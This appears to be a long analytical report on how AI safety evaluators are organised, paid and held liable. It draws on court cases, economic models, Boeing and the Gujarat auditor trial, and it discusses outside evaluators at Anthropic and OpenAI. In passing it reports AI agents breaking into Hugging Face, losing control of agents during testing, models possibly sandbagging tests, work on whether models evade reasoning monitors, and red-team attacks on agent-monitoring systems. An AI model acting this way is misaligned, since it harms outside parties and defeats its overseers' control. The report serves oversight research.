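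Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June, because nothing in the case showed that TÜV had reason to be suspicious. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision two years later. France's highest civil court set that judgment aside in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent. German and French courts therefore reached opposite results about the same certifier and the same fraud, although both countries had the same European rules on inspection.

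A duty that begins only when there is evidence of a problem gives a certifier little reason to look for that evidence. PIP's invoices could have alerted TÜV, but TÜV had no general duty to read them unless it already had other grounds for suspicion. The due diligence requirement limits this problem, though it is vague enough that courts can disagree about what it requires. An AI evaluator who receives only the developer's summary is in a similar position, because the warning signs may be in logs that nobody has asked to see.

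The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices, and notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Under the AI Act, a notified body that isn't satisfied with a developer's tests must run adequate tests of its own. Specific duties like these make it harder for a certifier to defend itself by saying that nothing looked wrong.

Making certifiers liable also has a drawback. If 10,000 patients each won the €40,000 that Schmitt claimed, the certifier would owe €400 million, far more than it could expect to earn from one manufacturer. A small AI testing organisation facing claims on this scale might decline to test the most dangerous models, where a second opinion is most valuable.

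### What contracts can shift

The companies involved can agree in advance how to divide the cost of a victim's claim, whatever the courts decide. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from certain claims. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, and suppliers of business software often set it at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

In an invented example, a hospital software firm pays an AI developer $2 million a year under a contract with such a cap. The model makes a dangerous mistake, and injured patients win $20 million from the software firm. The firm can recover at most $2 million from the developer, so the developer's retained share is at most 10%. But the patients never signed the contract, so the cap doesn't limit what they can win by suing the developer directly.

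To protect itself against that, the developer could require the software firm to indemnify it. If the patients then won the $20 million from the developer, the firm would have to reimburse it in full, and the developer's retained share would be zero. But the indemnity protects the developer only to the extent that the firm can pay. If the firm could pay only $5 million, the developer would bear the other $15 million, a retained share of 75%. A developer that had counted on full reimbursement would have tested its model as though it would bear none of the loss.

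Indemnities can also keep losses with the developer. Since 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have offered to defend paying business customers against some copyright claims over what their models produce. This gives the companies a reason to prevent copying, but safety evaluators mostly look for other faults.

An evaluator can limit its exposure in the same way. If it charges $500,000 and caps its liability to the developer at that fee, it bears at most 2.5% of a $20 million loss, compared with 44% in the efficient contract that Feess and Nell's analysis implied for the earlier example. It might also ask the developer to indemnify it against claims from victims. An evaluator with both protections would have little to lose in court, so its effort would depend on professional standards and its reputation.

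### The position in November 2026

In the United States, much outside checking still depends on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, NDTV Profit reported that month in *'Robust Internal Control'*. OpenAI has linked its agreements with four outside evaluators to the accord, ITPro reports. Signing does not give a company a defence against victims' claims or create new claims for victims to bring.

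Public promises can still create legal liability if they are misleading. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. He alleges that the company's safety assurances were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his office's claim that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them with too little oversight, in an environment that was "flawed and exploitable". OpenAI says its staff had validated the environment.

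No court has ruled on these allegations. The state is suing under its law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman cited steps the company had taken since July, including strengthening safeguards and publishing independent reports. OpenAI is thus already using outside reviews as evidence of care, at least in public.

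California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing. If a court counted one violation per defendant for 80 of these occasions, the two named defendants would owe only $400,000 in total. The court could count violations differently, and giving up profits might cost far more.

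An outside approval of a finished model would have been a weak defense against these claims, because the alleged harm came from training and testing. If the nuisance claim succeeds, developers will have to consider harm to outsiders well before the release decision, and an evaluator's approval at the end won't reduce their liability for harm from training and testing.

A revised European product liability directive will more directly increase the share of liability that developers keep. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product won't have to prove that the developer was careless, so an approval will lose much of its value as evidence of care. The developer could still cite it to argue that the product wasn't defective. If the victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent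 that kind of harm, the court will presume that it was defective, but passing every check won't create a presumption that it was safe.

Developers can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person under the directive, though they can generally agree with business customers on who ultimately bears the cost. The directive doesn't make certifiers liable, so a patient in Schmitt's position would still have to sue the certifier under national law. It also compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws.

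## Separate safety teams or testers inside the development teams

An AI company can put its testers in a separate safety team with its own head, or place them among the people who train the model. The choice affects how early the testers see a problem, how well they understand it, and how much they risk by reporting it.

### The case for each design

Suppose that ten days before a launch, an evaluator discovers that rephrasing a request gets the model to help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. If she works for the head of the project, she has to tell the person who writes her performance review that his launch must wait, whereas a manager in a separate team would not be responsible for the launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* cites critics of the company's recent reorganisation, who similarly argue that a safety team reporting to a research executive has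 less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product.

Supporters of putting testers inside development teams mainly argue that these testers can find problems earlier and know more about how the model was built. A tester who works alongside the training team may notice odd behaviour in an early checkpoint, when changing the training data takes a few days. She also hears about shortcuts nobody wrote down. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, made this case in July 2026, saying that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. His practical reason, given in a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

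Most companies that build frontier models keep their assessment teams separate from development, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Some add reviewers who challenge the assessors' methods and conclusions. But the Forum says the two teams work together well before the formal tests. Researchers and assessors discuss which planned training runs might produce a large jump in ability, and some follow benchmark scores during training. An unexpectedly low score can justify an investigation, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

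Testers can therefore have a separate manager and still talk to developers every day. The Forum presents most of these arrangements as ones developers "may choose", and offers no evidence on which of them help testers find more faults.

### How an adviser without a vote can decide

A separate team's influence depends on more than its right to be consulted. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over it. A chief executive who hasn't understood the test results will usually do best to follow an adviser who has, as long as the two want roughly the same thing. The adviser then has real authority over a decision that is formally the executive's.

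A simplified version of their model shows how this affects the adviser's effort. Let E be the chance that the executive comes to understand the evidence herself, in which case she makes her own choice. Otherwise she follows the evaluators if they understand it, which they do with probability e. They value having their recommendation adopted at b, and their effort costs them c·e²/2. The part of their payoff that depends on their effort is

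(1 − E)·e·b − c·e²/2

They do best by choosing

e = (1 − E)·b / c

Testers have less reason to work the more often the executive can decide without them. The results below use an invented value of 0.8 for b/c.

| Chance that the executive understands the evidence | Chance that the evaluators do | Chance that at least one of them does |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% |
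| 75% | 20% | 80% |

If an executive starts reading the raw results and understands them half the time, it becomes less likely that anyone at the company understands them. But an executive who never looks gives up control, and the evaluators may be more or less cautious than she would be. Suppose following them is worth a fraction α of what she would gain from her own informed choice. Leaving aside the time she saves, never looking is better on these numbers than understanding half the time only if α is above about 83%.

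Giving the evaluators the final say would give them a stronger motive to understand the evidence. Suppose the executive still understands it half the time but can now only advise them, and her preferred choice is worth half as much to them as their own. Their chance of understanding the evidence rises from 40% to 60%, because she can no longer overrule them. This is the economic argument for giving a safety team a veto, but the drawback is that the executive loses control.

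Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgent decisions among the conditions that increase subordinates' real authority. OpenAI's shorter release cycles probably produce both. A chief executive who approves a model every month has less time to study each one than if she approved one a year, so the people who brief her gain influence even if the written procedure stays the same.

The person deciding whether to release a model may follow the developers rather than the evaluators if the developers know the model better and can answer her questions on the spot. A separate safety team therefore needs access to the developers' logs and checkpoints. Without that access, it may have little effect despite its independence. Evaluators also have less reason to look for more problems if they see that nobody uses their findings.

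### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

A company might try to avoid conflict between its safety and product teams by asking one neutral group to investigate everything. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain in *Advocates* why two people with opposed goals may uncover more than a neutral investigator would.

Suppose a company plans to release a model to a few trusted customers. It would hold the model back if it got strong evidence of danger, and release the model to everyone if it got strong evidence that the safeguards work. If it gets both kinds of evidence, or neither, it keeps to its plan. Looking for each kind costs the investigator 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. The company can't see how hard anyone looks, and it can base rewards only on the final decision.

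In the first case, one neutral investigator receives a bonus whenever the company departs from its plan. Investigating one side gives a 40% chance of the bonus. Investigating both gives 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%, because strong evidence on both sides leaves the plan unchanged. The second investigation adds eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 12.5 to cover that investigation's cost of 1. The company then expects to pay at least 6 for two investigations that cost 2 in total. If each investigation succeeded at least half the time, no bonus of this kind would persuade an honest investigator to do both. A dishonest one could do both and, after finding strong evidence on each side, hide one side's evidence to get the bonus.

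The company could instead have one person argue for holding the model back and another for releasing it to everyone, and pay each only if their side wins. Each has a 24% chance of winning after investigating and no chance without evidence. A bonus of about 4.2 is enough to make investigating worthwhile, and the company expects to pay 2 in total, exactly what the work costs. Splitting the roles means that nobody loses the reward for finding evidence on one side by also finding evidence for the other.

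An AI company could have its safety team argue against release and its product team argue for it, with the chief executive deciding. Expert testers felt vaguely uneasy about the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release. Someone whose job was to argue against releasing it would have had a stronger reason to design a test for what was bothering them.

The theory works less well when one side can hide evidence that the other can't find. A developer may know about a fault that no evaluator would discover without the training records. Development teams are also usually much larger than safety teams, so the contest may be unequal. Evaluators rewarded for stopping releases have a reason to present doubtful findings as serious, much like those paid for each fault they find.

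Companies can also reward evidence directly, for instance by praising a well-supported warning that didn't change the decision. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to such contracts and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when they argue opposite sides. That result concerns the cost of getting advice and doesn't establish that a company would make fewer dangerous releases.

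### OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams closer to its researchers. This may have given testers better information but made it harder for them to oppose a release. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety, and the safety teams now report to her. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced he was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head under Glaese. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research executive.

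A dispute over one of these teams followed in August. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The change was reportedly part of a "streamlining" process (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

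An OpenAI spokesperson denied the *Financial Times* report, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. When Constantin added the denial on 18 August, the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

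In both accounts, different people lead the work on different subjects, but the accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists. Its leader, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, stayed at OpenAI to focus on AI that can improve itself, according to the Italian news report *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* by Adnkronos.

The disagreement matters most for dangers that cross subjects. For example, a model might be unable to design a pathogen unaided but able to break into a laboratory's network and use the data it finds there. The biology lead and the cyber lead could each test their own subject properly without anyone testing the combination. A central team might be more likely to think of testing it. Jain could also assign someone to do so, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether she has. But a cyber specialist who leads the cyber tests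 may design better ones than a manager covering every kind of catastrophe.

The reporting line also matters under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which bars the executive who monitors risk from running research or product development. Glaese would probably not qualify for that role, though OpenAI could give it to someone else.

To find out whether the reorganisation changed testing, an investigator would need to know, for releases both before and after July, how long evaluators had with the final checkpoint, which planned tests they dropped, and which warnings managers overruled. Published system cards rarely describe dropped tests or overruled warnings. The investigator could also compare the faults found before release with those that outsiders found afterwards, or plant known faults and count how many the evaluators caught.

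Even complete records would be hard to interpret. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month, which would probably have made any company test more carefully. Several experienced people also left. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) lists Heidecke, the company's head of ethics, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams, and cites a *Wired* report that the reorganisation of the alignment teams was messy. Losing people who know how to run the tests could matter more than changing whom they report to. Anthropic, which had its own security incidents that summer, might serve as a comparison, but neither company releases enough models for a reliable estimate.

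OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September counts slightly against the critics. A bad test result could evidently still block a launch under the new structure, although the company was under exceptional pressure at the time.

### Auditing the testers

Whichever design a company chooses, its directors need to know whether the tests and approval rules work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a proposal from December 2025, would give the job of checking them to a group outside both the development and safety teams. It distinguishes three levels of audit, whose findings go out of date at different rates.

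| Level | What the auditors examine | How quickly their findings become outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect real behaviour, and whether safeguards hold up under attack | Quickly, as people find new ways around safeguards |
| Surrounding systems | Access controls, monitoring and the response to incidents | More slowly |
| Governance | Who can approve or override a release, and what information they receive | Most slowly |

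An evaluator might ask a model thousands of questions and report a score. An auditor would then check whether the questions measured the right ability, whether the evaluator's doubts reached whoever approves the release, and whether a manager could override a warning without leaving a record. If a summary left out the evaluator's range of uncertainty, the auditor could catch the omission by comparing the summary with the full report, and tell the board.

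Auditing the decision process alone isn't enough. The proposal cites the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach, but had not fixed known flaws in its software. An AI company could similarly hold every required meeting and still rely on a useless test.

The auditors would report directly to the board, unlike a safety team that reports to an executive. A chief audit executive would draw up a plan for the board to approve. Companies could staff the function with their own employees, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees can examine sensitive material without sending it outside the company, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. Former safety staff would need a cooling-off period before auditing controls they had helped design. An outside firm can start sooner, but it may know less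 about the company's systems and may want to sell the company other services.

The proposal favours an internal chief who can bring in outside specialists. Companies can also change the arrangement as they grow, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced audit function to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

Speed is a harder problem because companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, while the proposal cites an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days. Three releases could pass between annual audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to half the time between releases. An annual cycle is better suited to reviewing the rules for making decisions than to reviewing the tests.

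Nobody has shown that internal audit makes AI testing more effective. In theory, though, evaluators should be more careful when an auditor reviews their tests than when someone else repeats them. An auditor who checks whether the tests were sound won't necessarily find the faults a careless evaluator missed, so the evaluator has little to gain by leaving them for the auditor.

### Approving changes to software

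Ordinary software companies release changes often enough for researchers to compare ways of approving them. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim did so in *Accelerate* (2018), using more than 23,000 survey responses collected over four years. Much of their work concerns DevOps, in which the people who write software share responsibility for running it. They asked whether someone outside the team, such as a manager or a change board, had to approve changes, or whether colleagues reviewed one another's work.

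Teams that needed outside approval released changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures. Needing approval was unrelated to the share of changes that failed. The 2019 *State of DevOps* report, by Forsgren and others, found that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers, and again found no evidence that this approval reduced failure rates.

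*Accelerate* also compared who wrote the automated tests, which is closer to the question of where to put testers. Teams performed better when developers wrote and maintained the tests. Tests written mainly by a separate quality team or an outside contractor were not linked to better performance. The book suggested that developers who are responsible for the tests write code that is easier to test and care more about the tests. It did not conclude that companies should get rid of their testers.

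Delays may explain part of the result on approvals, because a team that waits for a weekly meeting tends to bundle its changes together. Suppose, with invented figures, that each change has a 2% chance of causing a failure. If a team releases 20 changes separately, each release has a 2% chance of failing. If it bundles them into one release, that chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Reviewers who caught half of the faulty changes would cut it to about 18%, which still looks far worse than 2%. A survey that measures failures per release could therefore understate how much reviewers help, although the delay that caused the bundling would still be a drawback.

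The surveys also can't establish that outside approval caused slow releases. Companies with fragile systems or a history of failures may be more likely to set up change boards, and the respondents reported their own performance. Change board members often read a description of a change without testing it, so their record is weak evidence about evaluators who spend weeks testing a model.

The findings give reasonable grounds to doubt that adding a distant approver will reduce everyday faults. They are much weaker evidence about rare disasters. Engineers can often reverse a bad website update within minutes, but the harm from an AI model may be permanent.

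### Boeing employees working for the regulator

Aviation has a well-documented example of checkers who worked inside the company they checked. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers assess designs on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees worked among the engineers and were paid by the company, but were supposed to act for the FAA.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty data from a single sensor. The final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in September 2020, described several cases in which Boeing's representatives had failed to give the FAA important safety information. In some cases, a representative had raised a concern inside the company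 but had not passed it on to the FAA. These concerns included repeated MCAS activation and the effect of faulty sensor data.

In a 2016 internal survey that the committee also obtained, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the representatives were independent enough. The inspector general also found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

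Supporters of embedded testers could point out that someone inside Boeing noticed important parts of the problem years before the accidents. Critics could reply that the warning never reached the people who could have stopped the aircraft. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA had the formal authority to withhold approval, but Boeing had much of the real authority because it had the information.

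The findings show that pressure on embedded checkers can keep a serious concern inside a company. They can't show how often this happens, because investigators studied this aircraft after it crashed, and Boeing employees had also helped certify many aircraft that flew safely. They also don't show that FAA staff would have caught the fault if they had done all the work themselves. Boeing's representatives could approve parts of a design for the regulator, whereas testers inside an AI company usually only advise.

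Congress passed a law in late 2020 to protect such representatives from interference, and Boeing later changed how it managed them. In February 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA reported that these changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but hadn't removed them. Managers could still affect a representative's salary or furlough ranking. An AI company would leave its testers similarly exposed if it gave them an independent manager but let the head of research set their pay.

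## Outside evaluators: who chooses them, who pays, and what they may publish

Boeing paid the people who checked its designs for the regulator, and its managers could affect their careers. An outside evaluator avoids that problem, but a company that dislikes the evaluator's report may choose someone else next time. The strongest experimental evidence on how the terms of hiring and payment affect a checker's work comes from pollution auditors in western India.

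### A trial with pollution auditors

The state of Gujarat required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report the readings to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to keep the old system for two years and the rest to use the new one.

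Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Independent technicians then went to a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors.

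The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical gap between one plant's reading and the average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The researchers tested the reforms as a package, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, or the higher fee might have caused most of the effect. The trial also counted false readings rather than hours of effort, so an auditor who never climbed the chimney would have been counted the same as one who climbed it and then changed the number.

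Pollution is also easier to check than the safety of an AI model. Technicians measuring the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon. Still, the trial shows that the same professionals can do much better work when the company they are checking no longer chooses or pays them and someone checks a sample of what they report.

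### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

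Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in a few defined categories, but METR can then object publicly without revealing what it removed. These terms were a change of position for Anthropic. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

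METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

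SecureBio has an incentive to please the company it is reviewing, because that company will decide afterwards whether to promote it. SecureBio may well ignore this incentive, but the Gujarat trial removed incentives of this kind.

Anthropic's announcement also sets a standard of independence, under which evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR accepts no payment for its work with AI companies, although they give it access to models and the computing credits to use them. It can afford this because it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, as it reported in August. However, METR can't evaluate the companies' models unless they give it access. Experts quoted by Reuters also worried about independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

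Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that a team that size will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators station permanently in large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of them. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports his argument. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the three later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

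### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four organisations will work inside the company, each on a different subject.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring a model's reasoning could detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also agreed provisionally on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

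Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's behaviour late in training. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to a technical service than an audit, but Goodfire also plans to publish some findings.

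Apollo's terms, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, are the most detailed. Apollo will publish two reports that set out its methods, its conclusions and any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

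The rules on staff interviews are tighter. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

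Asking for confirmation can be reasonable, because an engineer may be mistaken about a system that another team runs. But Apollo then has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and the company may be able to guess who said it. An employee with something awkward to report might prefer to keep quiet.

### The promise of employee-level access

Three former OpenAI safety researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's September promise of employee-level access. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that outside auditors were negotiating with the company over small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why the negotiations were happening, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

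All three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. According to thezvi, OpenAI fired them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. They therefore have a dispute with the company, but anyone can compare the published terms with the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI also approves the individual members of some assessment teams, Mother Jones reports. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

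OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. It says its procedures balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Apollo's announcement says OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security risk, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

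The security concern is serious. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. METR now has staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

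But Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, document rooms and records of which files an evaluator opened. OpenAI is providing a secure on-site environment, which should make leaks less likely without restricting whom the assessors talk to. Anthropic, which has similar secrets to protect, is encouraging its staff to talk to METR. Security therefore explains keeping some files closed better than it explains limiting conversations.

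### How the arrangements compare

| Evaluator | Who selects | Who pays | What it can see | Who can publish | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no payment | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk teams do | METR, subject to limited redactions it can dispute | No such power announced |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not reported | Material for one chapter of a risk report | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval | No such power announced |
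| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not reported | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Apollo, subject to redactions and rules on staff remarks | No such power announced |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no payment | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | Not reported | No such power announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not reported | Selected models, tests, results and safety case documents; approved staff | Transluce, but nothing on models that only staff use | No such power announced |
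| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not reported | "Deep access" to models and systems, not defined | Goodfire will publish some findings; terms not reported | No such power announced |

An evaluator can refuse to endorse a model. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic still released the model in February 2026.

The companies have adopted only part of one of the Gujarat reforms, in that METR takes no payment from them. Random assignment would be difficult, but not impossible, while so few organisations can do the work. OpenAI could have agreed on four subjects and four qualified organisations, and let someone else decide which organisation took which subject. Repeat measurements would be easier to arrange. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests, without the first knowing in advance which ones.

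### Why publication matters for the company's own tests

The plants in Gujarat polluted less once their auditors became stricter, whereas the developer in the earlier example became less careful once evaluators began to check its work. The earlier formula for the developer's effort allows for both results. A better second check makes the developer look harder for faults if R, its loss when the check finds a fault, is greater than s·L, its share of the loss when a fault escapes, and less hard if R is smaller. The Gujarat plants bore little of the harm their smoke did to the neighbours, but the regulator could cut off their electricity or order them to close. Their R was therefore well above their s·L, and honest auditors gave them a reason to clean up.

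For an AI company, publication may account for much of R. If evaluators report a fault privately and the developer repairs it before anyone else hears, the fault does the developer very little harm. A published finding can embarrass the company and worry its customers. Suppose the developer bears a quarter of the loss from an escaped fault, using the same invented figures as before (p = 0.2, L = 100, c = 25).

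| Arrangement | Faults the developer finds | Escape probability |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluators | 20% | 16% |
| Evaluators catch half of the rest; a finding costs the developer nothing | 10% | 9% |
| Evaluators catch half of the rest; a finding costs it 25 | 20% | 8% |
| Evaluators catch half of the rest; a finding costs it 75 | 40% | 6% |

Outside evaluators reduce the number of flaws that get past testing in every case, because this developer was testing badly to begin with. But the developer does half as much checking as before when findings stay private, and twice as much when findings are public and expensive for the developer.

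The drawback is that, in the last row, the developer would rather the evaluators missed a fault, because it loses 75 if they find it and only 25 if they miss it. A company that chooses its evaluators, sets the scope of their work and decides whom they can interview has several legitimate ways to make a miss more likely. Stronger publication rights therefore make it more important that someone other than the company controls selection and access. In Gujarat, the reform that made the readings more dangerous to the plants also ended their control over the choice of auditor.

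Some delay before publication is reasonable, because if an evaluator has found a way around a model's safeguards, publishing it at once would help attackers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time to fix problems before a report comes out. The delay needn't reduce R by much, provided the report still describes the fault after the company has fixed it.

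In 2025, METR advised OpenAI on its tests of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and recommended clearer criteria for OpenAI's danger thresholds. METR's summary originally compared an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version to explain how the company had followed up. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential, as METR (2025) disclosed in a footnote. The removal didn't change METR's conclusions, but it left readers without the evidence of how METR's advice had affected OpenAI's work.

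### Checking the reasoning and testing the model

An outside evaluator can examine the company's tests or run different ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls the first approach "confirmation" and the second "robustness assessment". In confirmation, the evaluator may rerun some of the company's tests, review whether they measure the right thing, or review the argument that the results show the model is safe. In a robustness assessment, the evaluator uses methods it chooses or tries to break the safeguards as an attacker would.

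METR has done both kinds of work at Anthropic. For METR's review of a 2025 risk report, Anthropic shared internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees (METR, 2025). In a later review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions and the difficulty of getting well-judged answers to such surveys. More testing would not have exposed this weakness, because it was in Anthropic's reasoning.

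In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and had also found new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who only read the systems' design documents would probably have missed these vulnerabilities.

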